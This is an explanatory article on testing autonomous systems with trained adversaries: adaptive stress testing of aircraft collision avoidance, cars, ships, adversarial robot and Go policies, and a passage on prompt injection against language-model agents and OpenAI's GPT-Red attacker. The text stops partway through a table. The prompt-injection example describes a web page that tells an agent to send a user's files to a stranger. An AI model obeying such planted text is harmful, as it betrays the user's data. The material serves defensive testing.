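# Red-teaming autonomous systems with learned adversaries

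## Testing an autonomous system by searching for its failures

In red-teaming with a learned adversary, engineers test an autonomous system by training a second program to make it fail. Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as its opponent, a role people have usually filled. A learned adversary tries something, gets a score for how close the system came to failing, and adjusts its next attempt. Researchers have built such adversaries for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, self-driving cars, game-playing programs and agents based on large language models.

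Most of the vocabulary comes from engineering. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews methods for testing software that controls physical machinery. The system under test is the one whose failures the testers want to find, such as the software that drives a car. Its environment is everything it deals with, such as the road, the weather and other traffic. A disturbance is anything in that environment that the adversary may choose. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives as examples the strength and direction of the wind and the movements of pedestrians and other vehicles. A failure is a run in which the system breaks a stated requirement. For two aircraft, the requirement might be that they never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the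 same moment. Whether a failure occurs depends on both the system and its environment, so nobody can tell whether a car will hit a pedestrian by examining the car alone.

Since real collisions are dangerous, testers work mostly in a simulator, a program that computes, step by step, what happens next given the current situation and a disturbance. They usually treat the system under test as a black box, meaning that they feed it inputs and watch its outputs without using knowledge of how it works inside. Corso and colleagues also apply the term to systems that are too complex to reason about explicitly, so a neural network with billions of parameters can be a black box even to a company that can read every parameter.

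### Why random testing is slow

The simplest test draws disturbances at random, in the proportions in which they occur in real use, and counts the failures. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound on p is the failure rate at which this chance is only 5%, so testers solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the bound is about 3/n. If 300 runs all pass, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in a hundred. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million runs with no failures. If one of the n runs fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

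In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet does no worse, its operators would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take longer to occur the safer the cars were. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

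Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had reached 271 million by September 2026, according to the report linked in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million, but 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies in them and the same software drives them all. Common crashes can be measured over fewer miles. An independent study covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) counted 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes, enough to measure a rate. Human drivers would have caused about half a death over the same distance, so 50 million miles without a death is almost no evidence about a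 fleet's death rate.

A simulator makes each mile cheaper, but almost all randomly chosen runs are still uneventful. To find failures in fewer runs, testers score each run by how close it came to failure and favour disturbances that bring the next run closer. For collisions, the usual score is the miss distance, the smallest gap between the two vehicles during the run. A run that misses by two metres scores better than one that misses by fifty, although both are passes. Runs chosen this way are no longer a fair sample of real use, so the share of them that fail is not the system's failure rate.

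### Three tasks for a search

How much that matters depends on what the testers want to know. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks. Here, x is the whole sequence of disturbances in a run, f(x) is the resulting run, ψ is the requirement, and p(x) is how probable those disturbances are in real use.

- Falsification looks for any x such that f(x) violates ψ. One counterexample is a complete answer, and p(x) plays no part.
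- Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the x that maximises p(x) among all those for which f(x) violates ψ.
- Failure probability estimation computes P_fail = E[1{f(x) violates ψ}]. The expression in brackets equals one for a failure and zero otherwise, and E is the average over disturbances drawn from p.

Falsification, the search for any failure, is the easiest of the three, but its results can be nearly useless for road driving. Lee and colleagues point out that an oncoming car can always swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment. Falsification may find that crash repeatedly, and designers learn nothing from it because no driver could have avoided it. For this reason, their method, adaptive stress testing, looks for the most likely failure.

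Estimating the failure probability gives testers the most information. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) observe in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* that anyone who has worked out how failures are distributed has also found some failures and can pick out the most likely one. Estimating the probability also takes the most runs if testers use plain random sampling. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 96 events for 20% precision applies here too, so estimating a failure rate of one in a million that precisely takes nearly a hundred million runs. Importance sampling can reduce that number by making failures more frequent in the test and then correcting the count. A failure's estimated likelihood and the overall failure probability can be no more accurate than the model p(x) used to calculate them, which testers build from data or expert judgement.

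### What a proof can do that a search cannot

A search that finds no failures does not prove that the system has none, because it may have looked in the wrong places. Formal verification can settle the question by taking a mathematical model of the system and trying to prove that the requirement holds for every disturbance the model allows. In model checking, a program checks all the states and paths of the model. In automated theorem proving, it looks for a logical proof of the requirement. Some of these methods also produce a counterexample when the requirement does not hold. Lee and colleagues note that a theorem prover's failure to find a proof does not show whether the requirement holds.

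Formal verification is difficult because a system can have so many possible runs. Ten possible disturbances at each of fifty time steps give 10^50 runs. Verifiers avoid checking each run separately by discarding impossible paths and reasoning about whole ranges of inputs at once, but they still cannot handle large systems. Engineers then simplify the model or verify only part of the system, so the proof covers only what they modelled.

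Neural networks make verification harder. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes verifying them as an open problem. The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, but these problems involve either small networks or small changes to a given input. One long-standing set has 45 networks, each with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters, that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, but the problem is whether slight changes to the pixels of a given picture can change its label. The transformers, the type of network behind language models, were cut down to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. A test of an autonomous system must include the motion of the controlled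 machine as well as the network, and the competition problems that do so have between two and six state variables.

Verifiers can run out of time even on networks of these sizes. On a set of image classifiers trained to be robust, the leading verifier failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 checks within 1,000 seconds each. A proof is worth having where it is feasible, but for a complete driving system or a language model, the practical choice is between different ways of searching for failures.

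### Human red-teamers and language-model agents

One way to find failures is to have people design the tests. An expert in collision avoidance can write down dangerous encounters, or pick two or three quantities, such as speed and angle of approach, and test their combinations. Experts know which failures matter, and when a test doesn't cause one, they can see what to change. But they get tired, cost money, and test only what occurs to them. They are unlikely to think of a failure that requires four harmless-looking disturbances in the right order, several seconds apart.

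*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the shortage of human effort affects the training of language models at OpenAI. Developers collect attacks written by people or other models and train a model to resist them. Because the collections are limited in size, the model soon learns their particular patterns and stays vulnerable to an opponent who adapts.

Language-model agents are the systems most exposed to such opponents. These are language models connected to tools that let them search the web, open files, send messages or run commands, and they read the result of each step before choosing the next. An agent's instructions and the material it reads both reach it as text. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text where the agent will read it, to make the agent follow an outsider's instructions. For example, a user might ask an agent to compare hotels,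 and one hotel's web page might contain an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. Wallace and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, because the text arrives through third-party content. In the direct form, the person chatting with the model types the text to override the developer's rules. Developers try to prevent both forms by training models to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's, and the user's priority over anything a tool returns.

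In engineering terms, the agent is the system under test, the text of the web page is the disturbance, and a run in which the files leave the user's computer is a failure. The probability p(x) is harder to apply here. Meteorologists can say how often a given wind blows, but there is no comparable record of how often an attacker will write a given paragraph, and the attacker will choose whichever paragraph works. Wallace and colleagues therefore practise falsification, in which any valid attack counts, however unlikely its wording. Their trained attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in more of the scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest than human red-teamers did.

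### Training by trial

Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train such an attacker, improves a program's decisions through trial and reward. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the learner is in a state s at each time step, which describes the present situation, and chooses an action a using a rule called its policy, written a = π(s). The simulator then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the learner receives a numerical reward r. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, G = r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. When the learner is an adversary, its environment includes the system under test.

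In a simple example, a car approaches a crossing and the adversary controls a pedestrian. The state consists of the positions and speeds of both. The action is the pedestrian's change of speed over the next tenth of a second. The reward is zero until the run ends, when it is 100 for a collision and otherwise minus the miss distance in metres. At first the policy is nearly random, so the pedestrian wanders, and the car passes thirty metres away in one run and eight in another. The training algorithm makes the actions from the eight-metre run slightly more probable, runs the simulation again, and repeats this many thousands of times. The trained pedestrian might hesitate at the kerb until the car speeds up, then step out.

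The hesitation brings no reward when it happens. To give it credit, many algorithms learn a second quantity, Q(s, a), the return to expect from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible afterwards. General-purpose optimisers that treat a run as one long list of numbers have no equivalent, and Lee and colleagues criticise them for not exploiting the fact that a run unfolds in steps. The learner must also keep trying actions that look worse, or it will settle on the first thing that worked. Training gives the testers a policy, which they can start from new situations, as well as the failing runs it produced along the way.

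### The four parts of a learned adversary

Designers of an adversary have to decide four things, whatever system they are testing. One is what the adversary may change, which determines the failure space, the set of all failures reachable with the permitted disturbances. An adversary that can move a pedestrian at sixty miles per hour will find collisions that could not happen on a real street. Wallace and colleagues let their adversary alter one tool result or a few unimportant files, but never the file where users keep their standing instructions to the agent.

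The designers also decide what the adversary sees. It may see the full state of the simulator or only the outcome of each run, and it may or may not be allowed to practise on the target before committing to an attack. An adversary that sees more is likely to find more failures, but a real attacker, who sees less, could find only a smaller share of them.

The adversary may be rewarded for a collision, a small miss distance, a probable sequence of events, or a stolen file. Training optimizes only this reward, so if failure is defined carelessly, the adversary learns to produce failures that don't matter. GPT-Red gets a reward of zero for any attack that changes something it isn't allowed to change.

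The last decision is how to train the adversary, which can start from random behaviour, like the pedestrian at the crossing, or from a language model that already writes and reasons well. If the target stays fixed, the adversary learns the weaknesses of one version of one system. In self-play, the target trains at the same time and learns to resist, so an attack that once worked may later earn no reward.

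## How adaptive stress testing finds the most likely failure

Lee and several co-authors introduced adaptive stress testing, a method that searches for the most likely failure, in 2015 to test aircraft collision avoidance. Lee and colleagues published the full account in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2020.

### The objective and the reward

At each time step t, the adversary chooses a disturbance xₜ in the situation sₜ that the earlier steps have led to. The testers supply p(xₜ | sₜ), the probability of that disturbance in real use. Chance is assumed to enter independently at each step, so the probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The objective is to

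maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_{T−1} | s_{T−1}), provided that the run ends in a failure at time T.

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum, not a product, and it has no direct way to enforce the condition about failure. The reward deals with both problems. The adversary receives:

- R_E, which is zero or a positive number, if the run ends in a failure
- −d, where d is the miss distance, if the run ends without one
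- log p(x | s) at every step before the end.

The logarithm of a probability is zero for a certainty and falls further below zero the less likely the event, so every unlikely disturbance lowers the adversary's return. Because log(ab) = log a + log b, these penalties add up to the logarithm of the path's probability, and the return from a failing run is R_E plus that sum. R_E is the same for every failing run, and a larger number always has a larger logarithm, so the failing run with the highest return is also the most probable one. Lee and colleagues attribute this last step to the convexity of the logarithm, but the logarithm is concave, and the step requires only that it be increasing.

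All the rewards must count equally. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms give later rewards less weight, which here would penalize a late disturbance less than an equally unlikely early one. R_E must also be far enough above −d to outweigh the penalty for the improbable disturbances that a failure requires. Once the adversary has found a failure, the miss distance no longer matters. A violent collision gets no more reward than a marginal one, and the adversary spends the rest of the search looking for a likelier path to failure.

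### A three-step example

Suppose a run has three steps, each with a disturbance of size 0, 1 or 2. These sizes have probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the system fails if the three disturbances total 3 or more. The probabilities of all the failing paths add up to 0.00613, or about one run in 163. Let d be the shortfall from 3, so a run with a total of 1 has d = 2.

| Sizes, in any order | Number of orders | Probability of each | Sum of logs | d | Return |
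|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.729 | −0.32 | 3 | −3.32 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 0.0729 | −2.62 | 2 | −4.62 |
| 0, 0, 2 | 3 | 0.0081 | −4.82 | 1 | −5.82 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.00729 | −4.92 | 1 | −5.92 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 6 | 0.00081 | −7.12 | – | R_E − 7.12 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.000729 | −7.22 | – | R_E − 7.22 |

In each of the remaining failing paths, the disturbances add up to 4 or more, and none of these paths has a probability above 0.00009. The most likely failure therefore has disturbances of size 0, 1 and 2 in some order, which is slightly more likely than three disturbances of size 1. All six orderings are equally likely, and the search returns whichever one it finds.

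If R_E is zero, the path in which nothing happens has the best return in the table, −3.32, so even a perfect search would select it and report no failure. For the failing path to have the best return, R_E − 7.12 must exceed −3.32, so R_E must be more than about 3.8.

Even with a large R_E, passing runs score worse as they get closer to failure. Replacing a 0 with a 1 reduces the shortfall by 1 but lowers the log-probability by 2.30. The miss distance d is meant to guide the search towards failure, but the total reward guides it away. Multiplying d by more than 2.3 fixes this, and the failing path then scores highest even with R_E at zero. In a real simulator, d might be in feet or metres, and the choice of unit can decide whether the reward guides the search towards failure.

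### Searching a simulator that hides its state

Lee and colleagues tested an aircraft system that they received as a compiled program. The adversary could not read the program's internal state or restore an earlier one, so it could not learn which action was best in a given state.

A pseudorandom generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called the seed. At each step, the adversary gives the simulator a seed instead of a disturbance. The simulator uses the seed to draw a disturbance from p(x | s) and advances one step. It then returns the probability of that disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance. Because the same seeds from the same start always reproduce the same run, the list of seeds used so far can stand in for the simulator's hidden state.

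The search algorithm is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from programs that play Go. It builds a tree in which each branch is a list of seeds, and each iteration is one complete run from the start. Within the part of the tree that it has already built, the algorithm picks the next seed x that gives the highest value of

Q(s, x) + c √(ln N(s) / N(s, x)).

Here s is the list of seeds so far, and Q(s, x) is the average return of the runs that continued from s with x. N(s) is the number of runs that have passed through s, and N(s, x) is the number of those that then used x. The second term is large for seeds that the algorithm has rarely tried, and the constant c sets its weight. When a run reaches a list that is not yet in the tree, the algorithm adds it, completes the run with random seeds, and updates the averages on the run's path through the tree.

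There are far too many seeds to try them all, so the algorithm adds a new one at a given point only while the number already tried there is below k N(s)^α, where N(s) is the number of visits to that point. The aircraft tests used k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, which allows about 25 seeds after 100 visits and about 320 after 2,000. The best run may have come from a random ending that the tree does not store, so the algorithm separately records the best list of seeds and returns it when the search stops.

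In the three-step example, only 0.6% of random runs fail, but if the first seed draws a disturbance of size 2, 19% of the random continuations fail. With R_E set to 100, the average return after that seed is about 13, compared with about −3 after a seed that draws a 0. The algorithm therefore keeps building on the first step with the higher return, whereas plain random sampling starts afresh every time.

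Two neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the search cannot test a slightly sharper turn by adjusting the seed and can only draw another one. Each search also returns a path for only one starting situation, so a different start needs a new search.

### Near mid-air collisions with ACAS X

The system under test was a prototype of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). TCAS follows hand-written rules and projects each aircraft's course forward in a straight line, whereas the designers of ACAS X computed its advice by optimising against a probabilistic model of how encounters unfold (Katz, Moss and colleagues, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025). Both systems tell pilots to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate, typically 20 to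 40 seconds before a possible collision.

Lee and colleagues simulated each encounter for up to 50 one-second steps. They drew the starting positions from a statistical model built from radar data, and favoured starts that were likely to lead to a near collision. The adversary chose how the pilots would fly without an advisory, including their turns, climbs and changes of speed. After the first advisory, the pilots carried on as before for five seconds and then complied perfectly. They took three seconds to respond to any later advisory. The sensors had no errors, so every failure came from the movements of the aircraft and the timing of the advice.

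The search covered 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 runs for each, and found near mid-air collisions in 18 of them. In the other 82, either no failure was reachable from the starting conditions or the search missed it, and the results don't show which. The 18% is also not a failure rate for real flights.

They then grouped the 18 failures by hand. Several depended on two aircraft crossing in altitude during the five-second delay. In one, ACAS X advised the higher aircraft to climb, but by the time its pilot responded, that aircraft was below the other, so the climb brought the two together. ACAS X reversed the advisory, but the pilot's next delay left too little time. Other failures involved unusually fast turns, in one case about 1.5 times the standard rate, combined with a steep descent. In others, pilots manoeuvred against the advisory during the delay before obeying it. ACAS X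 resolved most such encounters, and usually failed only when the initial manoeuvre was very aggressive. Most of the 18 failures had more than one cause.

In another group of failures, two aircraft were about to pass at safely different altitudes when one suddenly accelerated towards the other. These failures were even rarer than the search's figures implied, because the simulator left out the traffic alert that real pilots receive before any advisory. Because of that alert, real pilots usually know that another aircraft is near, but p(x | s) in effect described pilots who had received no warning. Designers could make ACAS X intervene earlier in such cases, but it would then interrupt many safe flights.

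A further 100 searches, with three aircraft flying towards a common point, found 25 near collisions. In the most useful set, all three aircraft received the same instruction, so following it brought them closer horizontally without separating them vertically. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs. Normally, an aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others stays level while they climb or descend around it. In these encounters, all three received conflicting messages at once. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it for both ACAS X and TCAS. The adversary found it using only the reward, which suggests that it could also find design faults nobody knew about.

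Lee and colleagues compared the tree search with plain random sampling on 100 two-aircraft encounters, giving both methods the same computing time on a laptop. The tree search found more near collisions as the time increased, while random sampling found none at any of the time limits. This is good evidence that guided search finds rare failures faster than unguided sampling. It is weaker evidence for using reinforcement learning in particular, because the experiment did not include other guided methods, such as importance sampling or a general-purpose optimiser.

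### Finding where a new system is worse than the old one

A regulator deciding whether to replace TCAS also needs to know whether ACAS X fails in situations that TCAS handles safely. Differential adaptive stress testing looks for such cases by running two simulators side by side, one with each system. Both simulators receive the same seeds, so the pilots in each behave identically until the two systems give different advice.

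The adversary receives R_E if the new system fails and −d₁ if it does not, where d₁ is the miss distance in the new system's simulator. It loses R_E if the old system fails and gains the corresponding miss distance, d₂, if the old system does not. At each step, the adversary also receives the log-probabilities of the disturbances in both simulators. The best return therefore comes from a likely path on which the new system fails and the old one keeps the aircraft well apart. The tree search needs no changes because it can treat the two simulators as one larger simulator.

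Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting conditions for two aircraft and kept the ten best paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 ended in a near collision when the aircraft used ACAS X but not when they used TCAS. They then swapped the two systems' roles and found 39 paths in which only TCAS failed. Paths from the same start can be nearly identical, so the number of different starts is a better guide. The 28 ACAS X failures came from 10 starts, and the 39 TCAS failures came from 22.

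The paths show why each system failed. ACAS X waits longer before alerting, which helps it halve the number of alerts, but the delay can be dangerous when aircraft are climbing or descending very fast. In one encounter, both aircraft were closing vertically at more than 70 feet per second, and the advice to level off came too late for either to follow before they crossed. TCAS gave no advice in the same encounter, and the aircraft passed safely. The TCAS failures often involved a reversal of its earlier advice. In one, the aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude, and the pilots' delays in responding to successive advisories made the aircraft cross in altitude three times.

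The evidence for how much safer ACAS X is than the other system came from ordinary simulation of up to 75 million encounters, not from these counts. In those simulations, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by 17% to 54%, depending on the set of encounters. The differential search gave the developers specific cases to examine, and its results became part of the argument for certifying ACAS X. RTCA, the US body that develops aviation standards, accepted the system in September 2018.

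### A neural network takes over from the tree

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour, and replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network represents the policy. The network received the positions and velocities of the pedestrians relative to the car, and chose disturbances directly instead of through seeds. For each pedestrian, it set two components of acceleration and four errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity, so it could combine a pedestrian's movement with sensor errors.

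Koren and colleagues adapted a standard formula for following traffic so that the car would stop for pedestrians, but the car ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. They wanted to see whether the adversary would exploit this weakness, so they did not try to design a safe car.

The reward for a collision was zero. A run without one received −10,000, minus a further 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian. At each step the adversary also lost log(1 + M), where M is the number of standard deviations between the disturbance and the average one. The penalties for a run without a collision were so large that the adversary gained nothing by choosing ordinary disturbances that didn't cause one.

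| Starting situation | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, deep learning | Return, tree search | Return, deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the lane's centre | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from the lane's centre | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Tree search and deep learning both found collisions in all three situations, and deep learning found paths with better returns. Koren and colleagues conclude that deep learning needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search did, but it needed 43% for the pedestrian who started 4 m away. Their step counts for tree search are also the average for a single run multiplied by 100, which they considered necessary for confidence in the result. Without the multiplication, tree search took about 4.9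 million steps for the pedestrian at 2 m, 18,500 for the one at 4 m, and 16 million for the pair. Deep learning still needed fewer steps in the two harder situations, by factors of about 6 and 16, but it needed many more in the easy one, the pedestrian at 4 m.

Deep learning has a clearer advantage in the quality of the paths it finds. The tree search used one seed to set every disturbance at a given step, so it could not keep a useful movement while removing the sensor errors that came with it. These small errors built up over the run and lowered the return. Koren and colleagues recalculated the tree-search returns with the errors set to zero, but the results (−71, −15 and −104) were still all worse than those from deep learning.

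"Most likely" has a looser meaning here than in the original method, because log(1 + M) is only a substitute for log-probability. Under Koren and colleagues' bell-curve model of pedestrians, two disturbances of two standard deviations each are far more probable than a single one of four. But their reward function penalizes the pair more: 2 log 3, or 2.2, compared with log 5, or 1.6, for the single disturbance. Their deep-learning algorithm also discounted each step by 1%, so a disturbance 70 steps into a run was penalized about half as much as the same disturbance at the start.

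The car was at fault only in the collision with the pedestrian who started 4 m away. That pedestrian kept walking, and the car reacted too late because it had ignored them until they entered the road. The remedy was to make the car look beyond the kerb. The pedestrian was to blame in the other two situations. A 2019 follow-up, *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, addresses these unavoidable crashes and the method's tendency to find the same kinds of failure repeatedly.

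### Aircraft, trucks and ships in 2025 and 2026

Adaptive stress testing has since spread beyond the ACAS X and crosswalk experiments. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020), by researchers from Stanford, NASA and General Electric, applies it to software that predicts an aircraft's path. AdaStress, a package released under a NASA open-source licence, lets engineers use the method on their own simulators. According to its documentation on JuliaHub, it works with simulators that hide their random variables and with those that let the search choose them directly.

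Aviation developers now use adaptive stress testing alongside other methods. In a 2025 review, Katz and colleagues at Stanford and MIT Lincoln Laboratory describe it as a way to find weaknesses that nobody has thought to list. In their account, random and importance sampling are used to estimate collision probabilities, and formal methods provide guarantees. Flight tests show whether the simulators are realistic, but they cover few situations. The developers of the airliner version of ACAS X flew 279 scripted encounters in their two major development tests.

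Companies also use related searches whose details are less public. Kodiak, which makes self-driving trucks, built a tool called BreakPoint to look for situations likely to end in a collision. *Kodiak advances autonomous driving safety validation with two new AI tools* (Awan, 2026) reports that BreakPoint feeds realistic errors that change over time into the driving system. This revealed that the truck could misjudge the speed of stalled vehicles at industrial sites, a fault that had not appeared in road tests. Kodiak does not call this adaptive stress testing, but BreakPoint's errors serve the same purpose as the sensor errors in the crosswalk experiment.

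The most detailed recent experiment is in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026), which tested a simple collision-avoidance system that slows a ship and turns it to starboard. The system can respond to only one other vessel at a time, a weakness the researchers already knew about. The adversary steered two other ships by choosing up to five waypoints for each. An earlier version with one hostile ship had produced only near-collisions.

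Like Lee and colleagues, they had a simulator that hid part of its state. They chose a neural network with a memory of earlier observations over a tree search because they wanted a policy they could reuse from new starting positions. Training took more than five days on 64 processor cores. Over five training runs, the adversaries caused collisions in an average of 66.8 of 100 traffic situations, compared with 65.2 for a similar network without memory. Individual runs without memory ranged from 58 to 71, so the difference is little evidence that the memory helped. The tests used the same 100 situations as training, so the scores do not measure how well the adversary would do in unfamiliar traffic.

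Sitorus and colleagues move the reward further from the original objective. They replace the probability of each disturbance with a penalty for sharp changes of course, and they give the hostile ships a bonus for heading towards an interception. The penalty keeps the routes fairly smooth, but it does not measure how often real ships follow them. The collisions are therefore plausible failures, and there is no way to tell which is most likely.

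They also tested the effect of changing the system under test. The adversary from their main training run caused collisions in 68 of the 100 situations. When they altered the avoidance system to turn to port instead of starboard, the same adversary caused collisions in only 19. After further training against a random mixture of the two versions, it caused collisions in 55 against either version. Testers who reused the old adversary without retraining it would have concluded that turning to port was much safer.

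## Why a trained adversary finds failures people do not expect

The developers of ACAS X already knew that three aircraft could all receive the same instruction. In other systems, learned adversaries have found failures that nobody had reported. There are four likely reasons:

- The search can combine many small disturbances over time, while people tend to look for one cause.
- The reward contains no idea of how a sensible opponent behaves.
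- The adversary learns from the target's actual responses.
- The adversary makes far more attempts than people can.

Experiments on simulated robots and a Go program help separate these reasons, because researchers changed what the target could see, swapped one target for another, and retrained both the adversary and the target.

### Robots that win by lying down

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained adversaries against simulated robots that play two-player games. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Other researchers had trained both by self-play for at least 680 million simulator steps. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps. The new blocker could move only its own joints and had no access to the runner's network. Its only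 reward came at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

Compared with 47% for the ordinary blocker, the adversarial blocker won 86% of games without standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. In a penalty shoot-out, an adversarial goalkeeper also won without standing up.

To find the cause, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the runner's readings of the blocker's position with fixed values from a typical start. This made the runner worse against the ordinary blocker, whose share of wins rose from 47% to 78%. But the runner now won 99% of games against the adversary. The adversary's policy had not changed, so it must have been winning because the sight of its posture made the runner's network choose bad movements, not because it got in the way.

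An odd-looking opponent alone did not produce this effect. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp each won less than 1% of games against the same runner. In the penalty shoot-out, however, random and limp goalkeepers won as many as 30% to 50% of games, so oddness alone may explain some of the adversary's success there.

Gleave and colleagues also suspected that a target is easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what the target observes. In sumo wrestling between humanoids, 24 of the numbers the target observes come from the adversary's joints. Between four-legged robots, only 15 do, and the adversary did much worse. This fits the idea, but a four-legged robot is also harder to knock over, and the experiment did not separate the two explanations.

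### A weak Go player that beats KataGo

The robots played worse than people would, so their weakness might have come from poor training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked a much stronger target, KataGo, then the best publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all of its liberties, the empty points next to it.

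KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then checks how the game might continue. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays better than any human once it uses more than 128 visits.

KataGo had learned by playing itself. The adversary instead played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. In its tree search, it used its own network to choose its moves and queried KataGo's network to predict the replies. The adversary started with random play and would have lost every game against the full program, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against an early version of KataGo that did no search. They switched to a later version or a deeper search each time the adversary was winning often enough.

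Wang and colleagues' first adversary exploited the scoring. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, then ended the game by passing too. Under the computer-Go rules in use, a few stray enemy stones stopped KataGo's largest area from counting as territory. They then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games that followed.

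A second adversary, trained against the patched program, found a much more serious weakness. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

In one typical game, the adversary played so badly that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary started a small group that looked doomed. KataGo surrounded it, and the surrounding stones eventually formed a ring. Over more than 100 moves, the adversary enclosed the ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find, but it played elsewhere and lost the ring. In such games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the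 capture, often until the move before.

The adversary is otherwise a weak player. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

People can carry out the same attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team, studied the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot on the public server. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several leading programs. The weakness therefore does not depend on an exact sequence of moves.

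KataGo had been public since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before their adversary did. For testers, that matters more than who deserves the credit for these wins, which became a point of argument after *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* explained the attack online. One reader objected that a computationally intensive search had found the strategy. The article's author replied that chess players also prepare with computers and are still credited with their wins.

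David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested a cause in the comments on that article. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. Such a network can count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the total can travel round and include the same liberties again, which makes the group look safer than it is. Wu thinks large rings occur in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary games, so training rarely exposed the mistake. When Wu tested the idea by editing positions, breaking the ring removed the error, even when the small group inside remained surrounded.

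### New adversaries against repaired programs

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions in which the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary could no longer beat KataGo when KataGo used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

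*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of later versions of KataGo, which had received up to 1.4 years of this training, and of two other defences. For the first, the researchers ran nine rounds, each time training a copy of KataGo against the latest adversary and then training a new adversary against that copy. For the second, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which distant points can exchange information directly. They attacked every defended program with newly trained adversaries.

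| Defended program | Weakness exploited | Program's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
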